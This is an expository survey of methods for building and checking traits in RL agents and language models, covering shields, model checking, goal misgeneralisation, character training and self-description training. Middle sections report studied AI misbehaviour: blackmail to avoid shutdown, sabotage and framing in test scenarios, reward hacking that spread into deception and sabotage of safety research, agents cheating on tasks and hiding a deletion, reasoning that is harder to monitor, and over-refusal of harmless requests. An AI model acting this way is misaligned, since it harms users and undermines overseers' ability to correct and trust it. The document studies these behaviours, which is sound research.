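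For the tank, the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres if nothing flows out. From 93 litres the level would reach at most 99, but from 94 it could reach 100. The shield therefore intervenes seconds before an overflow could happen, when nothing looks wrong yet.

A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or replace a forbidden action after it chooses. Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, the tank and the submarine game Seaquest. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations without changing the agent's performance. In most of the other tasks, shielded agents also learned faster.

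If the shield replaces actions after the agent chooses them, the agent may never learn to avoid the forbidden ones, so the shield has to stay in place after training. The trait then belongs to the agent and the shield together. This is part of Ghasemi and Crowley's criticism of rule-based methods, which they say can guarantee compliance without producing a lasting disposition. They also consider such methods brittle when a situation is ambiguous or the rules don't cover it.

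The guarantee holds only if the environment fits the model. Alshiekh and colleagues' algorithm therefore counts any behaviour that the model rules out as a win for the shield. If a faulty valve lets in 3 litres per second, more than the model allows, the tank can overflow despite the proof. The shield also needs correct information about the current situation, which in Seaquest it read from the simulator's internal state.

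Some rules can be imposed without a model. If a van must never turn left, designers can remove left turns from its list of actions, provided it can still reach its destinations. This is a firmer guarantee than any penalty provides, but the van can then never make an exception.

### Shields for uncertain environments

The original shield blocks an action if it has any chance of making a violation unavoidable. In a warehouse where people move unpredictably, this could block every action available to the robot. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a tool that uses probabilities instead. It calculates the risk of each action as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The paper's example shield blocks actions with a risk above 5% within the next 15 steps. If every action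 exceeds the threshold, the shield allows the least risky one.

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. A robot that takes ten separate 5% risks has a 40% chance of at least one accident. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the agent a risk budget for the whole run. Suppose the budget is 5% and the robot dashes past a forklift with a 2% chance of a collision. If it gets past safely, its remaining budget is at most (0.05 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 3.1%. After a second safe dash, the budget is at most about 1.1%. The shield then won't let the robot choose a third dash with certainty, but the robot could still choose one with a probability of about a half.

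The method also handles unknown probabilities. If the robot has recorded two collisions in 200 dashes, the estimated risk is 1%, but the true risk could easily be 3%. The method therefore calculates a range that contains the true probability with high confidence, and builds a shield that works for the worst value in that range. More data narrows the range, so the shield can allow more actions. In experiments, these shields kept agents safe, while shields built from single estimates sometimes allowed more violations than intended.

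### What each method promises

A penalty for passing the doorway only expresses a preference, which enough extra reward can outweigh.

A limit the robot has met in training bounds an average, such as one trip in ten. It applies to the mix of trips in training and the policy the designers measured. As Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, methods based on multipliers also can't guarantee safety at every moment, so the robot may break the limit many times while it learns.

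A shield enforces a rule at every step, during and after training, as long as the model and the sensors are accurate. Probabilistic shields only keep the chance of a violation below a stated level, and if the shield's model comes from data, that limit holds only with a stated confidence.

### Testing a sample of episodes

The simplest check is to run the agent many times and count violations. If the agent breaks a rule in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So after n episodes without a violation, 3/n is an approximate upper limit on p with 95% confidence. The limit is 1% after 300 such episodes and 0.1% after 3,000.

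Bastani and colleagues' decision tree played 50 perfect games of Pong. By the exact formula, this result rules out only failure rates above 5.8%, so it is consistent with the fault that a solver later found. Maree and Omlin plotted three routes without a left turn. Even if they had drawn the three destinations at random, these plots would rule out only failure rates above 63%.

The limit is valid only if the test episodes resemble the ones the agent will meet in use and the designers test one finished agent. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of episodes has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 episodes. If designers train 20 such agents and keep any that pass, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass.

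### Checking every input

If an agent has few possible inputs, designers can try them all. Maree and Omlin's agent moves on a six-by-six grid and observes only how far away its destination is horizontally and vertically. Each distance is a whole number from −5 to 5, so the network has at most 11 × 11 = 121 inputs. A computer could run all of them almost instantly. If the network didn't choose a left turn for any of them, the agent would never turn left, whatever its route.

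If the agent chooses actions at random according to the network's output, left turns will always have some small probability. The same check then gives the largest probability of a left turn over the 121 inputs. If that were 0.1%, the chance of at least one left turn in a 50-step episode would be at most about 5%.

Whether the agent reaches its destination must be checked separately, because it depends on a sequence of moves. This would take at most 36 test runs for an agent that doesn't act randomly, since the starting cell is always the same and the grid has 36 cells. With two agents on one grid, the left- and right-turn checks would need 2 × 121 inputs, because each network receives only its own agent's distances.

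The number of possible inputs grows quickly as agents observe more. If the agent also observed the distances to one other vehicle, there would be 121 × 121, or 14,641, possible inputs. A map of 15 by 15 squares, each either wall or floor, has 2²²⁵ possible versions, far too many to try.

### Model checking and network verification

*Probabilistic model checking* uses a model of an agent's environment to calculate the probability that the agent will break a rule, without running episodes. Once the policy is fixed, the model gives the probability of every next state, and the model checker solves the resulting equations for the probability of a violation.

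Suppose the robot has to cross four slippery cells. In each, it has a 90% chance of moving on, a 9% chance of slipping but staying in the cell, and a 1% chance of hitting a shelf. The chance x of hitting a shelf before leaving a cell satisfies x = 0.01 + 0.09x, so x is about 1.1%. Over four cells, the chance is 1 − 0.989⁴, or 4.3%. This calculation is exact for the model, whereas sampling would only give an estimate. The same model can also give the robot's long-run action frequencies and entropy rate.

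Pranger and Könighofer build on Storm, a widely used model checker, and mention COOL-MC, a tool that applies model checking to trained policies. The main difficulty is the number of states. In a 25-cell warehouse, a robot and three people can be positioned in 25⁴, or about 390,000, ways, and a robot and ten people in more than 10¹⁵. Modellers therefore leave out whatever doesn't affect the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues' model of the tank had only 602 states, and their program built each shield they timed in two seconds or less on a desktop computer. Pranger and Könighofer warn that simplifying a model without losing the guarantee takes considerable expertise. Their tool writes the models automatically for a set of small grid worlds.

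*Neural-network verification* checks a whole range of inputs at once. Suppose a network receives the distance x to the nearest pallet, between 0 and 1 metre, and two of its internal units both equal x. The agent turns left if the first unit minus the second minus 0.5 is positive. The result is always −0.5, so the agent never turns left. But a simple verifier that tracks each unit's range separately, as 0 to 1, calculates that the result is between −1.5 and 0.5, so it can't rule out a left turn.

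If the verifier divides the distances into three equal ranges, it bounds the result between −0.83 and −0.17 in each, which proves the rule. With ten inputs, dividing each input's range into three would produce 59,049 pieces. Better verifiers track how units depend on each other and need fewer pieces, but the work can still grow steeply with the network's size.

This kind of verification covers single decisions, so it can prove that a robot never turns left but not that it will reach the charger. The rule must also be stated in terms of the network's inputs. "Stop if there is a person ahead" is easy to state when the distance to a person is an input, but nobody can specify which combinations of pixels show a person. Verification can be combined with shielding. Pranger and Könighofer cite a method that uses network verification to find the regions where an agent is unsafe and switches on a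 shield only there.

### The coin at the end of the level

These checks can establish what an agent does in the situations they cover. They are much less informative about the goal it has learned, because several goals can lead to the same behaviour in all of those situations.

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on many different levels, all with the coin at the far right. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents usually ignored it and went to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent remains competent under a distribution shift (a difference between the situations in training and those it meets later) but pursues the wrong goal.

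A success rate can make the wrong behaviour look like an imperfect version of the right one. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple program that always moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. The trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the wall on the right while the coin lay behind it.

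Langosco and colleagues also tried to work out which wrong goal the agents had learned. The critic, which estimates future reward, gave the highest values at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. This suggested that the goal was to reach the end wall. The researchers then made the wall passable. The agent reached it in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The critic and the policy had learned different substitutes for the coin, so inferring the agent's goal from its value estimates would have given the wrong answer.

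### How often training must show the difference

An obvious remedy is to move the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had less success in a maze where a mouse searches for cheese. The cheese was always near the upper right corner, and the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

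*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most α in average return. If α is no larger than ε, and training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible, training can stop while the mouse still always goes to the corner.

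In one set of experiments, agents given ordinary training on random levels learned the wrong goal in two of three tasks until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right goal. In the third task, 1% was enough. When such levels are rare, testing on the training distribution would be unlikely to reveal the wrong goal. If they make up 0.01% of levels, a test of 300 random levels has a 97% chance of including none.

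One remedy is to look for levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and the one the agent gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in exactly those levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so training increasingly uses them. When 1% of the original levels had the cheese away from the corner, all the regret-based methods taught the right goal. The strongest method combined level editing with a solver that found the best possible return. It did well in all three tasks even when only one in 100,000 original levels was informative.

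The best possible return is usually unknown, however, so regret-based training has to estimate it. In a task with keys and chests, the method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training when it relied on estimates. Regret-based training also needs levels where the two goals require different behavior, or a way of creating them, and a correct reward in those levels. A designer who hadn't thought of moving the cheese might not have built a generator that could move it.

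Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested mice with the cheese in 122 positions, keeping the walls and the starting point fixed. The resulting map shows where each mouse finds the cheese and where it doesn't. This tests the cheese's position almost exhaustively, but only for one arrangement of walls.

### Preferences left over from training

An agent may also face a choice that never came up in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of cases, following colour rather than shape.

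In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices by training 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents had one target, and the other 96 learned a second target after the first. The researchers then tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the chance of choosing object A over object B depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs. Testers can therefore learn something about untried choices from tried ones, at least among similar objects.

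Here, shape generally influenced the agents more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw with lines and gems. The agents also kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second, even for features that the second target didn't have. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second target's new features, so reversing the order of training could change the final preferences. A warehouse robot retrained for a new charger might therefore still prefer objects that look like the old one, even if it reaches the new charger every time.

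### Changing incentives, partners and surroundings

Ghasemi and Crowley propose two further tests of whether a trait lasts when the agent's surroundings change, but they have not yet run them. An *incentive flip* changes which behaviour is rewarded, and a *partner swap* changes whom the agent interacts with.

Langosco and colleagues' version of the keys-and-chests task resembles an incentive flip. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but the test reversed the ratio, so half the keys were useless. The agent still tended to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it was carrying.

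The result of an incentive flip depends on what the agent can observe. Suppose someone doubles the bribes offered to Vishwanath and Omlin's immigration officer after training. If the officer's network doesn't receive the size of the bribe as an input, the officer will behave as before, so the test reveals little about its honesty. If it does, the test shows whether the officer also refuses larger bribes. If training continues under a limit on bribe-taking instead of a fixed penalty, the multiplier will rise until the officer meets the limit again.

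Faria and colleagues trained leader agents to signal their goals, each alongside a follower with a fixed policy. Pairing each leader with a new follower would show whether its signals work for anyone else. For a warehouse robot, the same test could replace coworkers who always give way with some who don't.

The most informative tests separate two things that always went together in training, such as the coin and the end of the level, or the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong. A tester has to suspect that the agent is relying on the wrong one before testing for it. If the agent fails, its designers know that it has not learned the intended goal. If it passes 300 levels with the coin in random places, they can put its failure rate in such levels below about 1%, but it may still rely on another feature that the tests did not vary.

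The table compares how precisely designers can state each trait and how they can check it.

| Trait | How precisely designers can state it | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| Action frequency | Exactly, once they specify which situations the average covers | Count actions in sampled episodes, or calculate the frequency from a model of the environment |
| Forbidden action | Exactly, if the agent's inputs show when the rule applies | Try every input, verify the network over ranges of inputs, or use model checking for whole episodes |
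| Predictability | Exactly for a given predictor, for example as an entropy rate | Measure prediction errors in sampled episodes, then ask people to predict the agent |
| Legibility | Exactly for a given list of goals and a given model of the observer | Calculate the modelled observer's belief, then ask people to guess the goal |
| Intended goal | Loosely, because different goals can fit the same training rewards | Separate the goal from suspected substitutes and see which one the agent pursues |

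## Training traits into language models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and every token it chooses becomes part of the next state. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, so that it assigns a probability to every possible next token in any context. They then use examples and reinforcement learning to turn it into an assistant, and try to give it traits such as honesty.

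Developers can make three different claims about a language model trained to have certain traits: that it behaves as intended, that it describes its own behaviour accurately, and that people can interpret its internal computation. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

### A penalty for changing

In reinforcement learning for language models, a reward r(y) usually rates the whole response y. The developers subtract a penalty for departing from a *reference model*, typically the model as it was before this stage of training:

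J(π) = expected r(y) − β × D(π‖π_ref)

D is the KL divergence, here with natural logarithms, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises J gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a charger fits an old phone. The correct answer is no, but the reference model says yes 70% of the time and no 30% of the time. The reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. The best policy gives the correct answer 54% of the time at β = 1, 76% at β = 0.5, and almost always at β = 0.1. But if the reference model gave the correct answer only once in a million times, the best policy would give it just 2% of the time even at β = 0.1.

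The formula looks like Maree and Omlin's, but their prior, [0, 0.6, 0.4], described the driving they wanted. A reference model is another neural network, whose probabilities vary with the context, and nobody wrote it to describe a trait. The penalty preserves the reference model's behavior, good or bad, so the trait has to come from the reward or the examples.

A list of action frequencies can't express honesty, because the same answer, such as "yes", can be honest with one customer and false with the next. In the immigration game, the researchers could mark refusing a bribe as the honest action in advance, but open-ended text has to be judged in context, one response at a time. People can't read millions of responses, so the judge is often another language model, and training rewards whatever that model rates as honest.

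### Written characters

The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* traces the practice of writing down a model's traits to 2021, when researchers at the AI company Anthropic aimed for an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. A year later, they trained a model only on people's preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, because they expected other techniques to work better for honesty. In December 2022, they introduced a constitution, a plain-text list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise responses. *Character training* now means shaping a model's personality with such documents.

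Anthropic's *persona selection model* argues that human-like behaviour is the default in AI assistants and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. If so, character training mostly adjusts characters, including villains, that the model has already learned from text.

### Showing the action and showing the reason

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public comparison of ways to train such a trait. In its tests, Claude, Anthropic's model, works as an agent in a fictional company and can reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong. In one test, Claude reads emails showing that the person about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In another, it can sabotage a competitor's research, and in the third, it can frame someone for a crime.

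The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas. The researchers had Claude generate thousands of them and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model declined the unethical option. In another version, they generated the responses with added instructions, such as to think carefully and act openly within established rules, and removed the instructions before training. The model also declined the unethical option in these responses, but it discussed the reasons more.

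In a third dataset, the user rather than the AI faces a dilemma and asks for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be allowed to affect without human approval. The model declines to pick a number because it lacks knowledge of the grid and the decision belongs to the people responsible for it. It suggests separate rules for reversible and disruptive measures.

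The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option after each kind of training, averaged over the three tests.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, ordinary refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, refusals with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
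| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand demonstrations of the right action reduced wrong actions by only a third. Adding reasons to the demonstrations worked much better. Training on advice worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas and used about 1/28 as much text.

The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing it, Claude reread each response alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the response. Without that step, the rate of unethical choices was 19%. The results were also worse when the researchers selected responses with the model that normally supplied rewards in training than when they used a judge that simply checked for the unethical action. They suspect that the reward model, like Claude itself, had a poor understanding of good behaviour in these situations.

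### Why the narrow fix stayed narrow

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that looks for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, while the model trained on advice did best in the audit's overall category. They warn that training directly on such dilemmas makes the known test useless as a warning sign but leaves the general problem in place.

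Their released models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

According to the researchers, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. It treats the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continues as an AI in such a story might. When they gave the AI in the sabotage test a name other than Claude, it misbehaved considerably more often, which fits this account. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all the safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools.

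The CoinRun results suggest why demonstrations alone might not be enough. An agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end could have learned to seek the coin or to seek the end of the level. Likewise, ten thousand refusals to sabotage a rival could reflect a general commitment to honest means or a habit of declining whenever there is an obvious temptation in a set of emails. Written reasons narrow down the possibilities, and advice about copyright disputes or power grids rules out a habit tied to one kind of plot. This explanation fits the data, but no experiment has tested it by looking inside the models.

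Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether the reinforcement learning meant to teach good behaviour had accidentally rewarded blackmail, or whether training for other skills had encouraged it. They rejected both explanations, partly because the models kept improving during further reinforcement learning. But that training used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so the improvement doesn't rule out that training in programming or other tasks had encouraged blackmail.

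### Documents, stories and unused tools

The same researchers tried changing what the model had learned from text. They generated documents about Claude's constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, along with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They trained a model on these before it learned to act as an assistant. With a large set that emphasised the stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although neither the documents nor the stories were about blackmail. (This experiment started from an earlier stage of training, so its rates aren't comparable with those in the table.)

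Some of the stories showed characters handling criticism calmly or setting boundaries, and narrated the characters' thoughts. Adding about 12,000 of them cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content was responsible or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

The model learned the contents of its constitution better from documents than from the same information rewritten as questions and answers. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas a conversation in which an assistant states unfamiliar facts may teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

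They also added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations. The models improved somewhat faster on the tests, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. This change required the least effort, and its effect suggests that training without tools had taught the models to behave well only in settings without tools.

The effects of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but again only in environments that target harmlessness. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which describes AI agents that design such training, acknowledges that nobody tested whether the agents' improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That case is harder because a reward for completing tasks can conflict with the trait.

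The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human preferences made it behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned when programming.

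Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions cyberattacks by Claude and other AI systems on real people and computers, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. This is consistent with the earlier results, which show that some training data generalise better than others. Training on advice can work much better than direct training and still fail to carry over to many situations. Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of zero on their tests doesn't guarantee the same behaviour elsewhere.

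### Solutions that a checker can follow

All of that training aimed at good behaviour. Other researchers have trained models to produce output that people can check or use to predict what the models will do.

An early example is the prover-verifier game, which Kirchner, Chen and colleagues described in 2024. A language model, the prover, solves school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover receives reward for solutions that the verifier accepts, which must be correct in its "helpful" role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrain the verifier on the new solutions and repeat the process.

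Training only for correct answers had made solutions harder to follow. As the game went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The researchers call a solution legible if it is easy to check, which does not mean that an observer can infer the model's goal from it. A legible solution may also differ from the calculation that produced the answer.

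### Rewarding accurate self-descriptions

A language model can also describe its own behaviour, but the description is often wrong. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, how it handled requests that encourage discrimination. It answered that it wouldn't respond to them, but it complied when they asked it to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers.

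Their method rewards a model when its descriptions and its behaviour agree:

1. The model responds to a request.
2. Separately, and without seeing that response, it describes how it handles requests of that kind.
3. A scoring program or another model judges how well the description predicts the response.
4. Training makes high-scoring descriptions more likely, or high-scoring responses, or both.

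*Explanation training* changes only the descriptions, and *behaviour training* changes only the responses. A KL penalty limits changes to the responses in the first case and to the descriptions in the second.

The first test of explanation training used imaginary coins, because a program can score descriptions of them exactly. A model learned to produce flips for 100 named coins with different probabilities of heads. It also learned to state the probability for 50 of them, but saw only flips for the other 50. A stated probability is scored by using it to calculate how likely the model's own flips were, then taking the natural logarithm. If the model produces seven heads in ten flips, stating 0.7 scores −6.1 and stating 0.5 scores −6.9, so accurate reports score highest.

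The researchers then applied the method to 40 of the coins for which the model had seen only flips. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 if the stated biases match the model's flips perfectly and 0 if they do no better than always stating the average. R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65. On ten coins left out of this training, it reached 0.64, close to the 0.62 of a model that had learned the true biases of all the other coins. The model had evidently learned something general about reporting its own flips.

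### Safe behaviour and accurate rules

For the main experiment, Pres and colleagues used 756 requests that test a model's limits. The description was a rule of two or three sentences stating what the model would and wouldn't write for a kind of request. No program can decide whether a response follows such a rule, so copies of the model with different ethical outlooks judged the responses. They should all agree on whether a response follows a precise rule, but might disagree if the rule is vague, such as "be respectful".

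A model can satisfy this objective without becoming any more useful, since one that says it refuses everything and then does so is perfectly consistent. Some models drifted towards giving the rule "be safe" for every request, which doesn't help anyone predict what they will do. The researchers therefore asked for rules in a fixed form and penalised refusals that the rule didn't call for.

To test the rules, the researchers had Google's Gemini predict whether the model would refuse new requests, with and without seeing the rule. The *gain* in the table is the improvement in accuracy as a share of the largest possible improvement. For example, going from 60% to 80% is a gain of 0.5, and a negative gain means the rule made the predictions less accurate. Gemini also wrote requests that the model should refuse according to its rule, and the researchers checked whether the model refused them.

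| Training | Successful attacks | Gain from seeing the rule | Refused when the rule says so | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | −0.09 | 36% | 1–3% |
| Explanations only | below 15% | 0.81 | 92% | 3% |
| Both | 3.5% | 0.66 | 91% | 7% |
| Behaviour only | 0.5% | −0.29 | 62% | 10% |

The model that best resisted attacks, meaning attempts to get harmful content from it, also had the rules that misled Gemini most. Its developers could truthfully call it safer, but anyone who relied on its description of itself would have predicted its behavior less accurately than someone who ignored the description. Explanation training produced descriptions that were more useful for prediction but less resistance to attacks. Training both behavior and explanations did slightly worse on each measure than the method that was best at it.

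Pres and colleagues say that behaviour training made the model safer, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. They do not consider this increase substantial, though it seems so for an assistant that people use every day. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from consistency, because a comparison model trained with a judge but no stated rule was slightly better than the behaviour-trained model at refusing the requests Gemini had written.

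The method can only correct descriptions of behaviour that comes up in training. Another model, Qwen3-8B, refused so rarely that a vague rule about its refusals could score as well as a precise one. The researchers expect the method to miss rare behaviours, and they didn't test it against deliberate attempts to make the rules fail. They also warn that it may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

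### Whether people predict the model better

Gemini's predictions don't show that a person would benefit. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using 28 volunteers and explanations by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model without Self-CTRL-style training. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a related question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the related question. They then saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and predicted again.

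Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. These results are mainly evidence that explanations make people feel they understand the model, though Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people. Language models in the volunteers' role gained far more accuracy, on average about 15 or 30 percentage points depending on the model, so they were a poor guide to how much people would benefit.

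The results depended on the second question. When it added background facts, the explanation raised accuracy from 76% to 82%. When it changed an assumption of the first question, people did worse than a coin toss both without the explanation (36%) and with it (40%). One volunteer noted that the explanation applied "if all conditions align", but a condition had changed. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also decided the second question.

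The explanations could also distract people. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. A rule trained to predict a whole class of responses might help people more than a justification of a single answer, but Pres and colleagues didn't test their rules on people.

### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

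Even an accurate self-description does not show how the model's network produces its behaviour. A model could correctly state that it refuses requests about weapons while its network reacts only to a few words that usually occur in them. The stated rule would predict its behaviour until someone used different words. Hong and Roth do not claim that GPT-4's explanations reflect how it reached its answers, and Self-CTRL rewards only agreement between two outputs.

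Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. So a model can describe its intended character without fully adopting it.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that the text is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team has therefore shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks to building tools that search a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. Such a tool might detect a lie even if nobody can understand the computation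 behind it.

### Counting how often agents cheat

Testers can measure a trait without relying on what a model says about itself, by giving the model many chances to violate that trait. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

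Each agent faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the testers run every variant five times. The published rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan reports 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* also reports 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

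Even the lowest rate is not negligible. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of comparable tasks has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 of them, and at 4.1% the chance is over 98%. Like a limit on average frequency, the rate doesn't show where the cheating happens. Across 25 scenarios, an agent with a 4% rate could cheat every time in one scenario or 4% of the time in each. A user could avoid the cheating in the first case by not giving the agent that kind of task, but this wouldn't work in the second.

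As with other sampled tests, the rate holds only for situations like those in the sample. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a similar test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate in that test, at 11%, and the next lowest was 39%. In Gray Swan's test, Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, and four OpenAI models had lower rates.

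Models may also notice that they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to reasoning about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, the reverse of what one might fear. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models.

Researchers can't tell from these rates which training produced the behaviour. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's general explanation that models often learn to cheat in training, when they get rewards for passing a check. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ in data, rewards, size and much else, mostly unpublished, and any of these could explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. To isolate a cause, researchers have to train the same model twice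 and change only one thing, as Kutasov and colleagues did when they left out the final rewrite.

In one version of Anthropic's experiment with manipulated rewards, the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the rewards was allowed. The Decoder reports that models trained with this permission showed far less deception and sabotage than models trained with strict warnings against cheating. Two models could therefore cheat equally often on a programming task but have very different characters, depending on what their instructions said about cheating during training.

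## Testing whether people understand the result

A cheating rate describes how an agent behaves, but someone who knows the rate may still be unable to predict what the agent will do next. To find out whether a built-in trait helps people more than a later explanation does, researchers would have to give one group an agent trained to have the trait, give a comparable group an agent whose behavior is explained afterward, and test what each group understood. No published study appears to have made this comparison directly, though several cover part of it.

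### The missing experiment

Suppose a company has two warehouse robots that make the same deliveries. One runs on an ordinary network. The other's training has taught it to take its first step towards the side where its goal lies. The researchers divide the staff into four groups:

| | Staff only watch the robot | Staff also get an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robot | Group 1 | Group 2 studies a small decision tree distilled from the network |
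| Robot with the trait | Group 3 | Group 4 reads one sentence that states the trait |

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) recommends including people who get no explanation, to check how well they do by guessing. Here, these groups also separate the effect of the trait from the effect of describing it. Suppose the four groups predict the robot's next move correctly 50%, 65%, 70% and 75% of the time. The tree then adds 15 points and the sentence only 5, but people still understand the robot with the trait better, mostly because its behaviour is easier to follow. Comparing only groups 2 and 4 would hide this.

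The test should also use situations that people didn't see while learning about the agent. *RACCER* (2023) describes a protocol in which participants see an agent in ten states with explanations, then predict its action in ten states without them. If the explanations stayed on the screen, participants could read the answers from them without learning anything about the agent.

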